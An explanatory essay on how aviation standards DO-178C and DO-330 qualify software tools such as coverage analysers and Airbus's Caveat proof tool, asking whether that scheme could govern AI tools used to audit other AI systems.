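# Tool qualification in aviation certification, and whether it could govern the AI tools used to audit AI

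## Why aviation qualifies the tools that check its software

Tool qualification is how a maker of aircraft or aircraft equipment shows a certification authority that it can rely on a software tool without having people check the tool's output. Engineers use these tools only on the ground, to generate code, run tests, measure how much of a program the tests have exercised, or search source code for forbidden constructs. A faulty tool can still affect the aircraft by introducing a mistake into the flight software or missing one that a person would have caught. Aviation rules classify tools by how much harm an undetected error could do and how much other checking the tool replaces, and they generally require more evidence as either increases.

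Auditors of AI systems now face a similar problem. Some use one AI system to examine another, and when they act on what the tool reports, software has taken over work that people used to do. Somebody then has to decide how much evidence to require that the tool works before accepting its results. Aviation has made such decisions tool by tool since the early 1990s. Whether its method could carry over to AI auditing depends on how the method works.

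### A standard that is not a law

The central document is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, finished it in 2011, and EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. Neither body is a regulator, so DO-178C has force because government agencies accept it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it through an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which recognises DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. The circular is not a regulation and is not mandatory, but an applicant (the company seeking certification) who chooses this route must follow the circular in all applicable respects.

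Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, takes the same position. Its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) adds that an alternative must meet the relevant requirements, ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and be approved by EASA for the particular product. These conditions are demanding, and DO-178C is in practice the main route to approval. RTCA's *FAA PMC Report* (2025) described a potential revision of the American circular, and RTCA's *FAA PMC Report* (2026) still ties that revision to an unfinished supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software.

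The applicant carries the burden of proof. It plans and does the work, keeps the records, submits some of them, and must hand over the rest if the authority asks. If the FAA chooses to stay out of the liaison process, the applicant needs only to produce the required documents to satisfy that part of the standard. So the authority mostly examines evidence that the applicant has gathered about its own product.

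The amount of evidence expected depends on the software level, a letter from A to E. Safety engineers set the level in a separate assessment of the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. At level A that effect is catastrophic, which usually means deaths and the loss of the aircraft. At B it is hazardous, at C major, at D minor, and at E there is no effect on safety.

The software's level determines which objectives the applicant must meet, such as showing that the source code conforms to the project's coding standards. Level A has 71 objectives, level B 69, level C 62, level D 26 and level E none. Higher levels also require more independent checking. For 30 of the objectives at level A, but only 2 at level D, someone other than the author must verify the item.

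DO-178C also describes activities for satisfying its objectives, but an applicant may adopt different ones with the authority's approval. For that reason, activities hardly appear in *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which reconstructed for the FAA the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. For level D, the argument reduces to two claims, that the high-level requirements faithfully refine what the aircraft system requires of its software and that the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. Level C adds low-level requirements and a software architecture between the high-level requirements and the program, so the applicant has to justify every step from system to code.

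Holloway and Graydon found two limitations that matter to anyone hoping to borrow the scheme. First, DO-178C relies heavily on a safety process outside itself. A program can satisfy its high-level requirements and still fail to do its job if those requirements poorly capture what the aircraft needs. Second, DO-178C seldom explains why a given set of objectives is enough. For example, it supports the claim that the high-level requirements are a faithful refinement with objectives on compliance, accuracy and consistency, and traceability. Neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why these suffice, so Holloway and Graydon could only record the assumption that they do. The lists look like the settled judgement of experienced engineers rather than a theory from which people in another field could derive the right objectives.

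### Several checks for one mistake

Under DO-178C, software verification relies on more than one check. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013), a guide with contributions from engineers at Airbus and the tool vendor AdaCore, lists "multiple verification filters" among the main principles of DO-178C.

The filters overlap. Suppose a low-level requirement says that a warning must sound at 250 knots or above, and the programmer writes code that sounds it only above 250. A reviewer who compares the code with the requirement may notice the missing case. If not, a test derived from the same requirement may expose it, provided the test uses a speed of exactly 250. If no test does, someone reviewing the tests for completeness may see the gap and ask for one. Tests derived from the high-level requirements may also catch the error. Any one of these checks can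 fail, but the hope is that they will not all miss the same mistake.

This is why it matters so much which checks a tool replaces. If software takes over one check and does it badly, the remaining checks can still catch the mistakes it misses. But if the applicant trusts the software enough to cancel some of those checks too, a mistake is far more likely to reach the aircraft.

### When a tool needs qualification

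Most software tools on an aerospace project need no qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. The rule does not cover tools that play no part in showing compliance with an objective. The Forum is a joint user group of RTCA and EUROCAE whose papers are informational and not binding, but the rule itself comes from section 12.2 of DO-178C.

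A code generator is a program that turns engineers' diagrams into source code. Suppose a company uses one to produce level A software. If its engineers check the generated code against the diagrams, a fault in the generator would show up as a mismatch, so the generator needs no qualification. If the company instead treats the code as correct without this check, the same generator must meet the most demanding level of qualification. The compiler, which turns source code into a program the aircraft's computer can run, is an everyday example of the first arrangement. Compilers are complicated and do have bugs, but projects commonly leave them unqualified because they test the compiled program anyway.

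Verifying a tool's output is a less attractive alternative to qualifying the tool when the tool is itself a checker. The Forum for Aeronautical Software specifies that the independent verification must then include confirmation of the activity that the tool is replacing. A reviewer can judge generated code by reading it, but reading a checker's report that it found nothing wrong doesn't reveal what the checker missed. Somebody has to repeat the check to confirm the report, which loses most of the saving from using the tool. The practical choice therefore tends to be between qualifying a checker and not relying on it. Anyone who wanted to rely on AI audit tools would face the same choice, because those tools are checkers.

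A second tool may confirm the first tool's output, which can make the first tool economical to use again. DO-330, the companion document on how to qualify a tool, discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. The applicant must then guard against a common-cause error, one fault that makes both tools wrong in the same way, for example by having separate teams build them or by choosing dissimilar technical approaches.

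Qualifying a tool gives the applicant certification credit, which is the authority's acceptance that the tool's output satisfies an objective. The credit applies only to a stated use on a specific airborne system, so no tool in aviation is qualified in general. The Forum contrasts this with IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, where qualification describes a level of quality that a tool has reached before anybody uses it. Pothon says companies cannot reuse a qualified tool on another system with no further work, as they would like to, because the plan for each system has to state the intention to use the tool. They can reduce the work by buying a package of qualification data, which many vendors sell, but they still have to establish that the data fits the environment in which the tool will run.

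The credit also does not carry over automatically when the tool or the environment it runs in changes. The FAA expects an analysis of what the change affects, and depending on the result, the applicant may have to verify the tool again. A change of workstation alone takes fairly little work, since the tool's user can assess it without help from the tool's developer, but a new version of the tool can require more.

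### Three criteria and five levels

If a tool needs qualification, section 12.2.2 of DO-178C determines how rigorous the qualification must be, based on the software level and which of three criteria the tool meets. The criteria describe what the tool could do if it were faulty and what the applicant wants to claim from using it.

Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software and which could therefore insert an error. The standard example is a code generator. Pothon thinks code generators and similar tools that produce configuration files may be the only examples.

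Criterion 3 covers a tool that could miss an error but not introduce one, when the applicant claims credit only for the item the tool produces or examines. A typical example is a program that checks source code against a coding standard. The applicant claims credit for one objective, that source code conforms to standards, and still performs every other review and test of that code.

Criterion 2 lies between them. As under criterion 3, the tool could only miss an error, but the applicant also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other process. A static analyser, which examines source code without running it, can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3. If it looks for arithmetic overflows, calculations whose result is too large for the computer to store, criterion 3 applies when a clean report serves only as a check of the source code. Criterion 2 applies when the applicant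 also cancels the tests that would have looked for overflows in the running program. According to Pothon, the two criteria differ only in the credit that the applicant claims, not in what the tool does.

The result is a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most rigorous, to TQL-5, the least. The table covers software levels A to D, from left to right, and omits level E because level E software has no objectives.

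| What the tool could do, and what the applicant claims | Level A (catastrophic) | Level B (hazardous) | Level C (major) | Level D (minor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and its result justifies dropping or reducing other processes | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

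The top left cell covers a tool that writes code for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, when nobody checks the tool's output. Such a tool needs the most rigorous qualification. The bottom left cell covers a tool that checks the same software's code against the coding standard. Because all the other checks stay in place, this tool needs only the least rigorous qualification.

The bottom row requires the same qualification whether the software's failure would be catastrophic or only a nuisance, probably because of the principle of several filters. As long as the other checks remain, a mistake that the tool misses has to get past them too, and at level A those checks are stricter and more numerous. Severity affects the tool's own qualification only where the tool can introduce errors or the applicant has removed other checks. A field without comparable checks around its tools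 could not copy the bottom row and expect the same protection.

The table also gives applicants an incentive to understate how they use a tool so that it lands in a lower row. The authority is supposed to catch this. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a working aid for the agency's software engineers, tells them to validate that the developer has assigned the correct level, given how the project uses the tool and the level of the software. It ranks this among the changes that most affect their work.

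### How two classes became three

The scheme is newer than the standard, which RTCA first published as DO-178 in 1982 and first revised in 1985. DO-178B followed in December 1992 after three years' work and was, according to Holloway and Graydon, a complete rewrite. Among many other changes, it increased the number of software levels, tied them to the worst effect of a failure, and introduced tables listing the objectives for each level.

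DO-178B sorted tools into two classes by what they did. Development tools could put an error into the software, so the applicant had to satisfy the same objectives for the tool as for the software itself. Verification tools could only miss an error, so the applicant only had to show that the tool did what its user required under normal operating conditions, and meet some routine requirements for version control and quality assurance.

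In December 2004 RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee to revise DO-178B. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the standard was thought to strike a good balance between effort and confidence, and the revision was meant to improve it "without raising the bar". The committee met from March 2005 to November 2011 and kept most of DO-178B.

Development tools became criterion 1 with little change in substance. The committee split verification tools into criteria 2 and 3 because the old class had applied one light requirement to two quite different claims. Criterion 3 applies when an applicant wants credit only for the check the tool performs, and criterion 2 when it also uses the result to satisfy objectives about things the tool never examined. Pothon describes this second claim as equivalent to removing one of the filters, on the argument that the tool's check is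 so thorough that the filter would find nothing more. For software at levels A and B, the committee decided that this argument needed firmer support than the old rules required, and set TQL-4.

So the requirements did become stricter for a few tools. Under the FAA circular, a company that wants to declare its older software equivalent to DO-178C can keep its old qualification process for a verification tool it qualified under DO-178B if the table gives TQL-5. If the table gives TQL-4, the company has to requalify the tool under the new document.

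The committee does not seem to have wanted to drive such tools out of use. A company that lacks the documents for TQL-4 can qualify the tool at TQL-5, claim credit only for what the tool directly examines, and keep doing the other checks. Pothon describes how the company might later claim the larger credit. It keeps records while using the tool at TQL-5, and these may show that some of the other checks never detected any errors. It can then propose to drop those checks. This is a fairly sensible approach, because the company removes a check only after running it alongside the tool for long enough to see whether it still finds anything. However, the records are weaker evidence if the software had few errors, because even a useful check would then have found little.

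### A method that other fields can adopt

The committee put the detailed requirements for qualifying a tool into a separate document, DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations*. DO-178C itself now covers only whether a tool needs qualification and at which level. According to Pothon, automated tools are potentially more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis, and the committee wanted companies to use them, provided there was assurance that a tool was at least as dependable as the manual work it replaced. The same reasoning applies outside aviation. A vendor who could put a tool through one qualification process and sell it to several industries would have more reason to qualify it properly.

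DO-330 is therefore independent of any one domain, although it uses the vocabulary of airborne software, its expected main use. For another field to adopt it, that field's own standard must state that DO-330 applies, set criteria for sorting tools, and give a rule for using those criteria to assign each tool one of the five levels. The objectives for each level are the same in every field. An appendix gives the criteria for ground-based air traffic software as a worked example.

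That division of labour leaves the harder part to the field adopting DO-330. Aviation could write its table because it had already agreed on software levels and on a list of the checks that a tool might replace. A field without these would have to settle both before it could say which level a tool needs, and DO-330 gives no guidance on this beyond the example.

DO-330 also covers the tools that companies use to automate parts of tool qualification. If each of these needed full qualification, so would the tools used to qualify it, and the process would never end. Instead, a tool that could introduce an error into the tool being qualified must meet that tool's own level, while one that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5, the lowest level. Criterion 2 has no counterpart here, so a tool that only checks stays at TQL-5 no matter how much other work its result replaces.

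The five levels require very different amounts of work. By the Forum for Aeronautical Software's count, a tool must meet 76 objectives at TQL-1 but only 14 at TQL-5. Level A flight software has 71, which fits Pothon's remark that qualifying a code generator takes an effort similar to that for the software itself. The Forum was responding to makers of unmanned aircraft, who feared that qualification would limit their choice of tools and restrain innovation. It replied that DO-330 makes the process look more daunting than it is, because most tools are TQL-5. A group drawn from the standard's own users and publishers might be expected to say so, and a count of objectives is a poor guide to hours or money, but the gap between 76 and 14 is too wide to result only from how objectives are counted.

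TQL-1 and TQL-5 also differ in the kind of evidence they require. At TQL-1 the applicant needs evidence of how the tool's developer specified, designed, coded and tested it, none of which is needed at TQL-5. The Forum calls TQL-5 a full black-box approach, because its 14 objectives mostly concern whether the user has stated what the tool must do and shown that it does so in the environment where it will run. A company can therefore qualify a commercial checker at this level without any data from the vendor. This is the scheme's most promising feature for AI tools, since the inner workings of a large neural network are difficult to document in the way TQL-1 requires. But a tool that checks the most critical software can qualify at TQL-5 only as long as the applicant keeps the other checks in place.

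## A test-coverage analyser qualified at the lowest level

A structural coverage analyser is a typical TQL-5 tool. It records which parts of a program run during testing, so engineers can see what their tests missed. Doing this by hand takes a lot of labour. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007), a report for the FAA, counted 31 commercial tools for the job. Many of them add probes, which are instructions that record each time the program reaches them, to a copy of the source code. The analyser falls under criterion 3 as long as the applicant keeps every other check.

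### What the analyser measures

The coverage an applicant must show depends on the software level. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision (an expression that is either true or false) come out both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition (a single true-or-false term within a decision) can change the decision's outcome by itself.

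Suppose a warning lamp should light when the engine is running (A) and either the oil pressure is low (B) or the oil temperature is high (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". Its three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for MC/DC. The letters in each test's name give the values of A, B and C in order.

| Test | Engine running (A) | Oil pressure low (B) | Oil temperature high (C) | Lamp |
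|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | on |
| FTF | false | true | false | off |
| TFF | true | false | false | off |
| TFT | true | false | true | on |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the lamp changes between them, so A can affect the outcome by itself. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. The saving over testing every combination grows with the number of conditions in the decision. Ten conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, but as few as eleven tests can achieve MC/DC.

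Suppose the test author forgets TFT. The programmer has also mistakenly entered the temperature limit in Fahrenheit, although the sensor reports Celsius, so C never becomes true. The other three tests pass. They even satisfy the coverage rules for levels B and C, because the lamp has been both on and off. A correct analyser reports that no test has shown that C affects the outcome. An engineer adds TFT, sees that the lamp stays dark, and traces the fault to the wrong limit.

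If the analyser wrongly reports full coverage, nobody has a reason to add the missing test, and the lamp will not warn of overheated oil unless the pressure also drops. Other checks may still catch the mistake, but the coverage check has failed unnoticed.

Even a correct report of full coverage doesn't prove that the code is right. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", all four tests still pass and achieve MC/DC. The lamp would light whenever the oil was hot, even after the engine had stopped.

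### From the plan to the final report

The applicant first states in its certification plan that it will rely on the tool, and gives the qualification level and the credit it seeks. The more rigorous levels require a separate plan for the tool, but at TQL-5 the certification plan can hold the information. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), the certification plan should describe the tool's functions and interfaces, the evidence the applicant will produce, and who is responsible for what. It should also cover any special considerations, such as how the applicant will ensure that the tool is deterministic, which in practice means that the same input always gives the same output. According to Rational's user guide to an early MC/DC analyser, the authority approves the planned use of the tool when it approves the plan.

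Next, the user writes the Tool Operational Requirements, which state what the tool must do and in what environment. They need to cover only the functions the project will rely on, so a company that uses only the coverage function of a large test package can leave out the others. A requirement such as "The tool shall measure MC/DC" would be too vague, because engineers disagree about what MC/DC requires. Santhanam and colleagues listed ten unsettled issues in the definitions of coverage.

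One of these issues arises in languages such as C, where the program stops evaluating a decision as soon as the outcome is certain. A document that clarified DO-178B suggested treating each condition in such a decision as a decision of its own. For the lamp, the minimum is four tests either way. For "(A and B) or C", the minimum drops from four tests to three, and those three can all pass even if the programmer has written "not B" instead of B. Santhanam and colleagues recommended accepting this weaker reading, although they did not all agree. A project's requirements for the tool have to specify which reading it uses, or nobody can tell whether the tool's answers are correct.

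The user then installs the tool on the project's workstations, with the project's compiler. The compiler matters because it may move or delete code to make the program faster, and the analyser must still match what ran to the right lines of source code.

To test the tool against its requirements, the user can run it on small programs whose coverage is already known. With all four tests of the lamp, it should report full coverage. Without TFT, it should report a gap at C. Without TTF, the correct result depends on which reading of MC/DC the requirements specify, because authorities accept two. On the strict reading, both A and B have gaps, since no two of the remaining tests differ only in A or only in B. The other reading, called masking, lets several conditions change at once if the logic shows that only one of them could have changed the outcome. FTF and TFT are then enough for A, because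 "B or C" is true in both, and only B has a gap.

Passing such tests shows only that the tool meets its requirements. DO-330 therefore also calls for validation, to check that the requirements fit the credit claimed. Suppose the user had asked for a tool that checks whether the tests have taken every branch in the program. A tool that did this perfectly would meet its requirements but could not support a claim of MC/DC, because the three tests that miss the wrong temperature limit also take both branches. According to Pothon, the user reviews the requirements for completeness and relevance to the credit, then runs the installed tool to see whether it meets all the project's needs, including any unwritten ones.

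DO-330 is more self-contained in this respect than DO-178C, which leaves the validation of flight software's requirements to outside processes. But a reviewer who misunderstands the MC/DC objective will not notice that a tool implements it wrongly.

The user also analyses whether any of the tool's known problems limits the credit. Pothon describes this objective as new and concedes that it may be difficult without data from the vendor. The committee kept it because a known limitation might undermine part of the claim. For example, an analyser known to ignore some kinds of statement could still earn credit for the rest if engineers themselves examined the ignored statements.

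Finally, the user archives the tool and its records under version control, and quality assurance staff confirm that the work followed the approved plans. The results appear in the summary that closes the software project, and an index of the project's software environment lists the tool's exact version.

### What the vendor's kit provides

LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* describes the qualification kit the company sells, which has separate packs for different functions, including structural coverage. The kit contains template requirements and plans, source code to run the tool on, test cases and expected results. The customer adapts the documents to its project, runs the tests on its own installation and records the results.

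A vendor builds a commercial tool before any particular customer has written requirements for it, so DO-330 adapts its usual order of work and splits the Tool Operational Requirements in two. The vendor writes one part, builds the tool from it and checks the tool against it. The customer adds what its own project needs, including any limits on how it will use the tool, and validates the tool against the combined requirements. The customer also establishes the need for qualification, installs the tool and deals with the authority. Each party keeps records and carries out quality assurance for its own share of the work.

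MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* states that the kit does not "prequalify" tools, and that the user is ultimately responsible for showing that the tool is adequate for its intended use. LDRA says that certificates from TÜV, a group of German inspection companies, are irrelevant to projects under DO-330. However thoroughly a vendor tests its analyser, it cannot know which compiler a customer will use, which reading of MC/DC the customer has agreed with the authority, or which other checks the customer will keep. According to LDRA, its tools always need TQL-5, but a customer who used the results to drop other checks could need TQL-4.

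Kits save work but reduce independence somewhat. If a vendor misunderstands how to treat a decision that contains the same condition twice, it will probably make the same mistake in the tool, the template requirements and the expected test results. The tool will then pass every test in the kit. The customer's validation is the main protection against this kind of common-cause error. A customer who adopts the template unchanged and runs only the supplied tests loses most of that protection.

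### What a black-box approach leaves unknown

TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box, so a coverage analyser can qualify even if nobody has measured how much of its own code the developer's tests exercised. At TQL-4, the applicant needs requirements that describe everything the tool does, some detail of its architecture, and verification that the tool complies.

The user of a TQL-5 tool knows how it behaved on the test suite, but a real project may contain thousands of decisions, some in forms the suite's author never thought of. To generalise from the suite to the project, the user must assume that the tool treats similar decisions in the same way. This assumption is reasonable for a conventional analyser, because it applies fixed rules to a language with a published grammar. But without access to the tool's design, the user has to guess which decisions it will treat as similar.

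Like the old rules for verification tools, TQL-5 sets few requirements for unusual conditions. A crash does little harm, because engineers notice it and get no coverage report. A plausible but wrong report is worse, and tests will reveal it only if someone has thought to look for it. The credit also depends on using the tool correctly. The Forum for Aeronautical Software stipulates that people must use a tool as intended in its qualification and understand how to use it correctly.

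### Using the tool again

DO-330 has separate rules for three kinds of reuse. A company can reuse an unchanged tool's qualification evidence if the new project needs the same level or a less rigorous one, and if the version, operational requirements and environment are the same. The new project's certification plan still has to declare the tool.

If only the environment has changed, for example to new workstations, the user analyses whether the earlier tests still represent the conditions in which the tool will run. The user also reviews its own verification and validation of the tool. For a coverage analyser with an automated test suite, rerunning the suite on the new machines would be a simple way to gather the evidence.

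If the tool itself has changed, the impact analysis is harder at TQL-5, because a customer who has never seen the tool's design cannot trace which functions a new version might affect. The vendor's release notes may help, but it is safer to rerun the whole suite and check the list of known problems for changes. MathWorks ties its kits to specific versions of its tools, so a customer who upgrades a tool also needs the matching kit.

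Under the FAA circular, a company with an established DO-178B process, including its process for qualifying tools, may keep using it on new projects if the company has already used it for software in a certified product and the process has no known deficiencies, such as those that audits or problem reports reveal. The value of this track record depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked for deficiencies.

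### Evidence on cost and effect

Santhanam and colleagues provide the best published evidence on how often coverage analysers go wrong. They wrote 165 test cases and ran most of them on three analysers. Aviation companies were already using two of the tools commercially, and Boeing had developed the third for its own use. The table combines the results for all software levels. A wrong report of "covered" is dangerous because it hides a gap in testing, whereas a wrong report of "not covered" mainly wastes time.

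| | Tool X | Tool Y | Tool Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 158 | 146 | 156 |
| Correct | 120 | 75 | 122 |
| Wrongly reported "covered" | 13 | 15 | 24 |
| Wrongly reported "not covered" | 11 | 26 | 3 |
| Other, including crashes and tests with no single right answer | 14 | 30 | 7 |

Santhanam and colleagues chose situations where they expected errors, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. They also do not say whether any project had qualified these versions of the tools, so the results cannot show which errors qualification fails to catch. But the results are relevant to two steps of qualification. An analysis of known problems would have missed most of the 52 wrong reports of "covered", because documented limitations accounted for only 6 of them. And a test suite written by outsiders found errors in every tool, which is a good reason not to rely only on the vendor's own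 tests.

Tool Z also shows why the test suite has to match the credit claimed. It wrongly reported "covered" in none of the 27 tests for statement coverage, 4 of the 23 for decision coverage, and 20 of the 106 specific to level A. A company that had tested it only on statement and decision coverage would have had little warning of how it handled MC/DC.

There is less evidence on cost, and most of it concerns other kinds of tools. For *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues (2007) surveyed the industry for the FAA about development tools, the class that became criterion 1. Respondents saw qualification as expensive, and the effort discouraged most developers from seeking it. Companies also rarely spread the cost over several projects, partly because none wanted to pay for a qualification that another could reuse for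 free. Only about 30 per cent of respondents had chosen a tool after extensive review and testing. The others relied on limited testing, the vendor's qualification package or the documentation.

The survey drew 28 responses at a conference and 14 more from a mailing list of over 700 people, so these percentages are only a rough guide. The complaints about cost do not carry over to TQL-5, which does not require access to the vendor's development data. Kornecki and colleagues found that to qualify a commercial development tool, a company needed full access to that data, including source code, unless the vendor had followed DO-178B from the start.

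*Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (Bhagat and Jingar, 2013) examines a more typical case. It compares the process a company used to qualify its in-house automated test equipment under DO-178B with the process in DO-330, and considers how an analysis of changes could support reuse of the earlier qualification. The case study covers what the new rules require of a company, but not whether following them reduces the equipment's mistakes.

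Later research has mostly had similar aims. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* presents simulated qualifications of two tools that analyse programs mathematically, and the documents were made public to help applicants and authorities. The project ran from 2014 to 2016 and investigated whether such tools could go through qualification at all. Costa and Martins systematically reviewed research on tool qualification to identify methods of complying with safety standards, the documents those methods produce and the difficulties practitioners face.

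No published study appears to measure whether qualification reduces errors, either in the tools or in the software they check. There also seems to be no public record of the errors users have found in tools after qualifying them. The case for TQL-5 therefore rests on engineering judgement and the other checks around the tool. A direct test would be fairly simple for coverage analysers. Researchers could run an independent suite like that of Santhanam and colleagues on qualified and unqualified versions of the same tools, and count the gaps each version missed.

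## A proof tool that replaced unit tests at Airbus

A coverage analyser can qualify at TQL-5 because engineers still perform every other check. Airbus wanted more certification credit for Caveat, a tool that proves mathematically that C source code meets its specification. The company used the proofs in place of unit tests, which run one function at a time and compare the results with the requirements.

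Airbus has used Caveat since 2002, according to *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009). *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes Caveat's introduction on a critical application for the A380 airliner, which required changes only to the design phase and the unit checks. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that proofs replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

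### What the tool proves about a function

Before the tool can prove anything, an engineer has to write the function's low-level requirements as a contract. The precondition is what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition is what must then be true when it finishes.

*Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) prints a real contract from an Airbus driver, written for the company's newer tools but based on the same principle. The contract covers a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. The function must read a 32-bit status word from the hardware exactly once. It must return "busy" if the word's busy bit is 1, "error" if the busy bit is 0 and the error bit is 1, and "OK" if both are 0.

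Suppose the code that should pick out only the busy bit also picks out the bit next to it. A tester tries three status words, one for each case, with all the other bits at 0, and the function passes. But if the neighbouring bit is 1, the function will return "busy" even when the transfer has finished.

A proof tool works backwards through the code from the postcondition to find what must be true at the start, rather than trying out values. For the "OK" case, it finds that the busy bit, its neighbour and the error bit must all be 0. In the contract, only the busy and error bits have to be 0, so the proof fails and the engineer looks for the reason. A successful proof would have covered all of the roughly four billion possible status words.

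Caveat derives these conditions automatically and tries to prove them, and an engineer has to help with the ones it cannot finish. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson 2017), a presentation by one of the developers of Caveat's successor, reports that Caveat was proving 96 per cent automatically by 2010. The remaining 4 per cent took engineers' time but did no harm, because the engineers could see that the proof was incomplete. It would be dangerous if the tool reported a proof of something false.

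### The checks that Airbus dropped and kept

Under the older process, engineers worked out the unit tests and their expected results by hand from informal requirements, ran the tests on the same type of computer as the aircraft's, and had colleagues review them. Unit proof replaced the tests for both normal and abnormal inputs, except those for run-time errors such as arithmetic overflow.

The unit tests had some chance of catching each kind of mistake in the table below. A proof is much better than testing at catching the first kind, but it is little or no help with the others.

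| Possible mistake | Proof of the source code | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| The code breaks its contract | Catches it for every input | Tests against the high-level requirements |
| The contract omits a case or demands the wrong result | Can reveal missing input cases, but not a wrong result | Manual review of the contracts |
| The compiler mistranslates the code | Misses it | Analysis of the compiled code, and later tests |
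| The program causes a run-time error | Assumes that this never happens | Coding rules, reviews and tests |
| The computer hardware has a defect | Misses it | The remaining tests on real hardware |

Airbus also kept its integration tests, which run the functions together. Caveat examines each function separately, with simple stand-ins for any functions it calls, so it cannot detect when a programmer has misunderstood what one of those functions does.

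Without unit tests, there is no unit-test coverage to measure. DO-333, the formal-methods supplement published with DO-178C, replaces this measurement with four other activities. The applicant must justify every assumption behind the proofs, show that the requirements are complete, rule out unintended data flows, and look for code that does not correspond to any requirement. Moy and Ledinot argue that unit proof at Airbus satisfies all four, partly through manual review.

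Completeness is the hardest of these to establish. In the transfer example, a tool can confirm that the three cases cover every combination of the two bits without overlapping, but it cannot determine whether the function should also have reported a transfer that never started. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements, and say that errors found in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

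In the later process that Brahmi and colleagues describe, Airbus engineers also stopped reviewing source code against the low-level requirements where unit proof applies. This leaves only the proof to check for coding mistakes inside a single function, though later tests might catch some.

The evidence on savings is thin. Moy and Ledinot write that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra checks, mainly because it makes maintenance easier, but they give no figure for Airbus. Brahmi and colleagues write that formal techniques had until then had a limited effect on efficiency, partly because preparing the inputs took so much work. Their new process was meant to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. They had no definite measurements, but were confident of reaching 50 per cent on their first two projects. They estimated that unit proof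 could cover about 90 per cent of the code.

Nearly everyone who wrote these accounts works for Airbus or its partners, and none of the accounts compares the errors found by proof with those found by unit tests on the same code. They describe the method consistently and in detail, but they are weak evidence that it finds as many errors as the tests did.

### The same use under two editions of the rules

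Airbus qualified Caveat as a verification tool under DO-178B. According to Souyris and colleagues, this meant defining a set of representative cases and checking that the tool gave the expected result for each. A coverage analyser would have had to meet the same requirement, even if its user had kept every other check.

The authorities did examine the method separately. DO-178B expected tests, so Airbus had to propose unit proof as an alternative method of compliance and get the authorities to agree. *Formal Methods in Aerospace* (Wiels, 2013) describes certification as a negotiation over each aircraft, with any special terms set out in a document called a Certification Review Item. Airbus justified dropping the tests by using proofs and reviews to show that its contracts were complete. This helps to show that a correct proof would be enough, but not that Caveat's proofs are correct.

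Under DO-178C, the same use appears to fall under criterion 2, because Caveat examines source code, whereas the unit tests it replaced supported objectives about the executable program. Pothon notes that DO-330 uses a proof tool to illustrate the difference between criteria 2 and 3. Airbus used unit proof on its most safety-critical programs, so Caveat would need qualification at TQL-4. If Airbus had dropped only the review of source code against low-level requirements, the use could have stayed under criterion 3, because that is the check Caveat performs.

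DO-333 now accepts proof as a method in its own right, but I don't think an applicant would be right to object that the tool therefore only automates the process that earns the credit.

 That objection overlooks the compiler. The proof covers the source code, while the credit concerns the program that the compiler produces from it.

### Removing a filter

Criterion 2 exists because a credit like this one removes one of DO-178C's overlapping checks. (Pothon's guide gives this reason for "criteria 3", but the context requires criterion 2.) For unit proof, the applicant argues that a few tests of a function cannot add anything to a proof that covers every input.

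This holds only if the tool works. Suppose a fault in the tool makes it accept 1 in 20 coding mistakes, and unit tests would catch nine-tenths of those. Dropping the tests means the same fault lets through 1 mistake in 20 instead of 1 in 200, ten times as many. The company is also less likely to discover the fault, because the obvious warning would have been a unit test failing on code that the tool had passed.

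TQL-4 therefore adds evidence about the tool itself: full tool requirements, more detail about its architecture, and verification against those requirements. The requirements cover even functions the project will never use, so that someone can check that these do not interfere with the rest. According to Pothon, the requirements should also identify how the tool can fail and define how it responds, to prevent wrong outputs.

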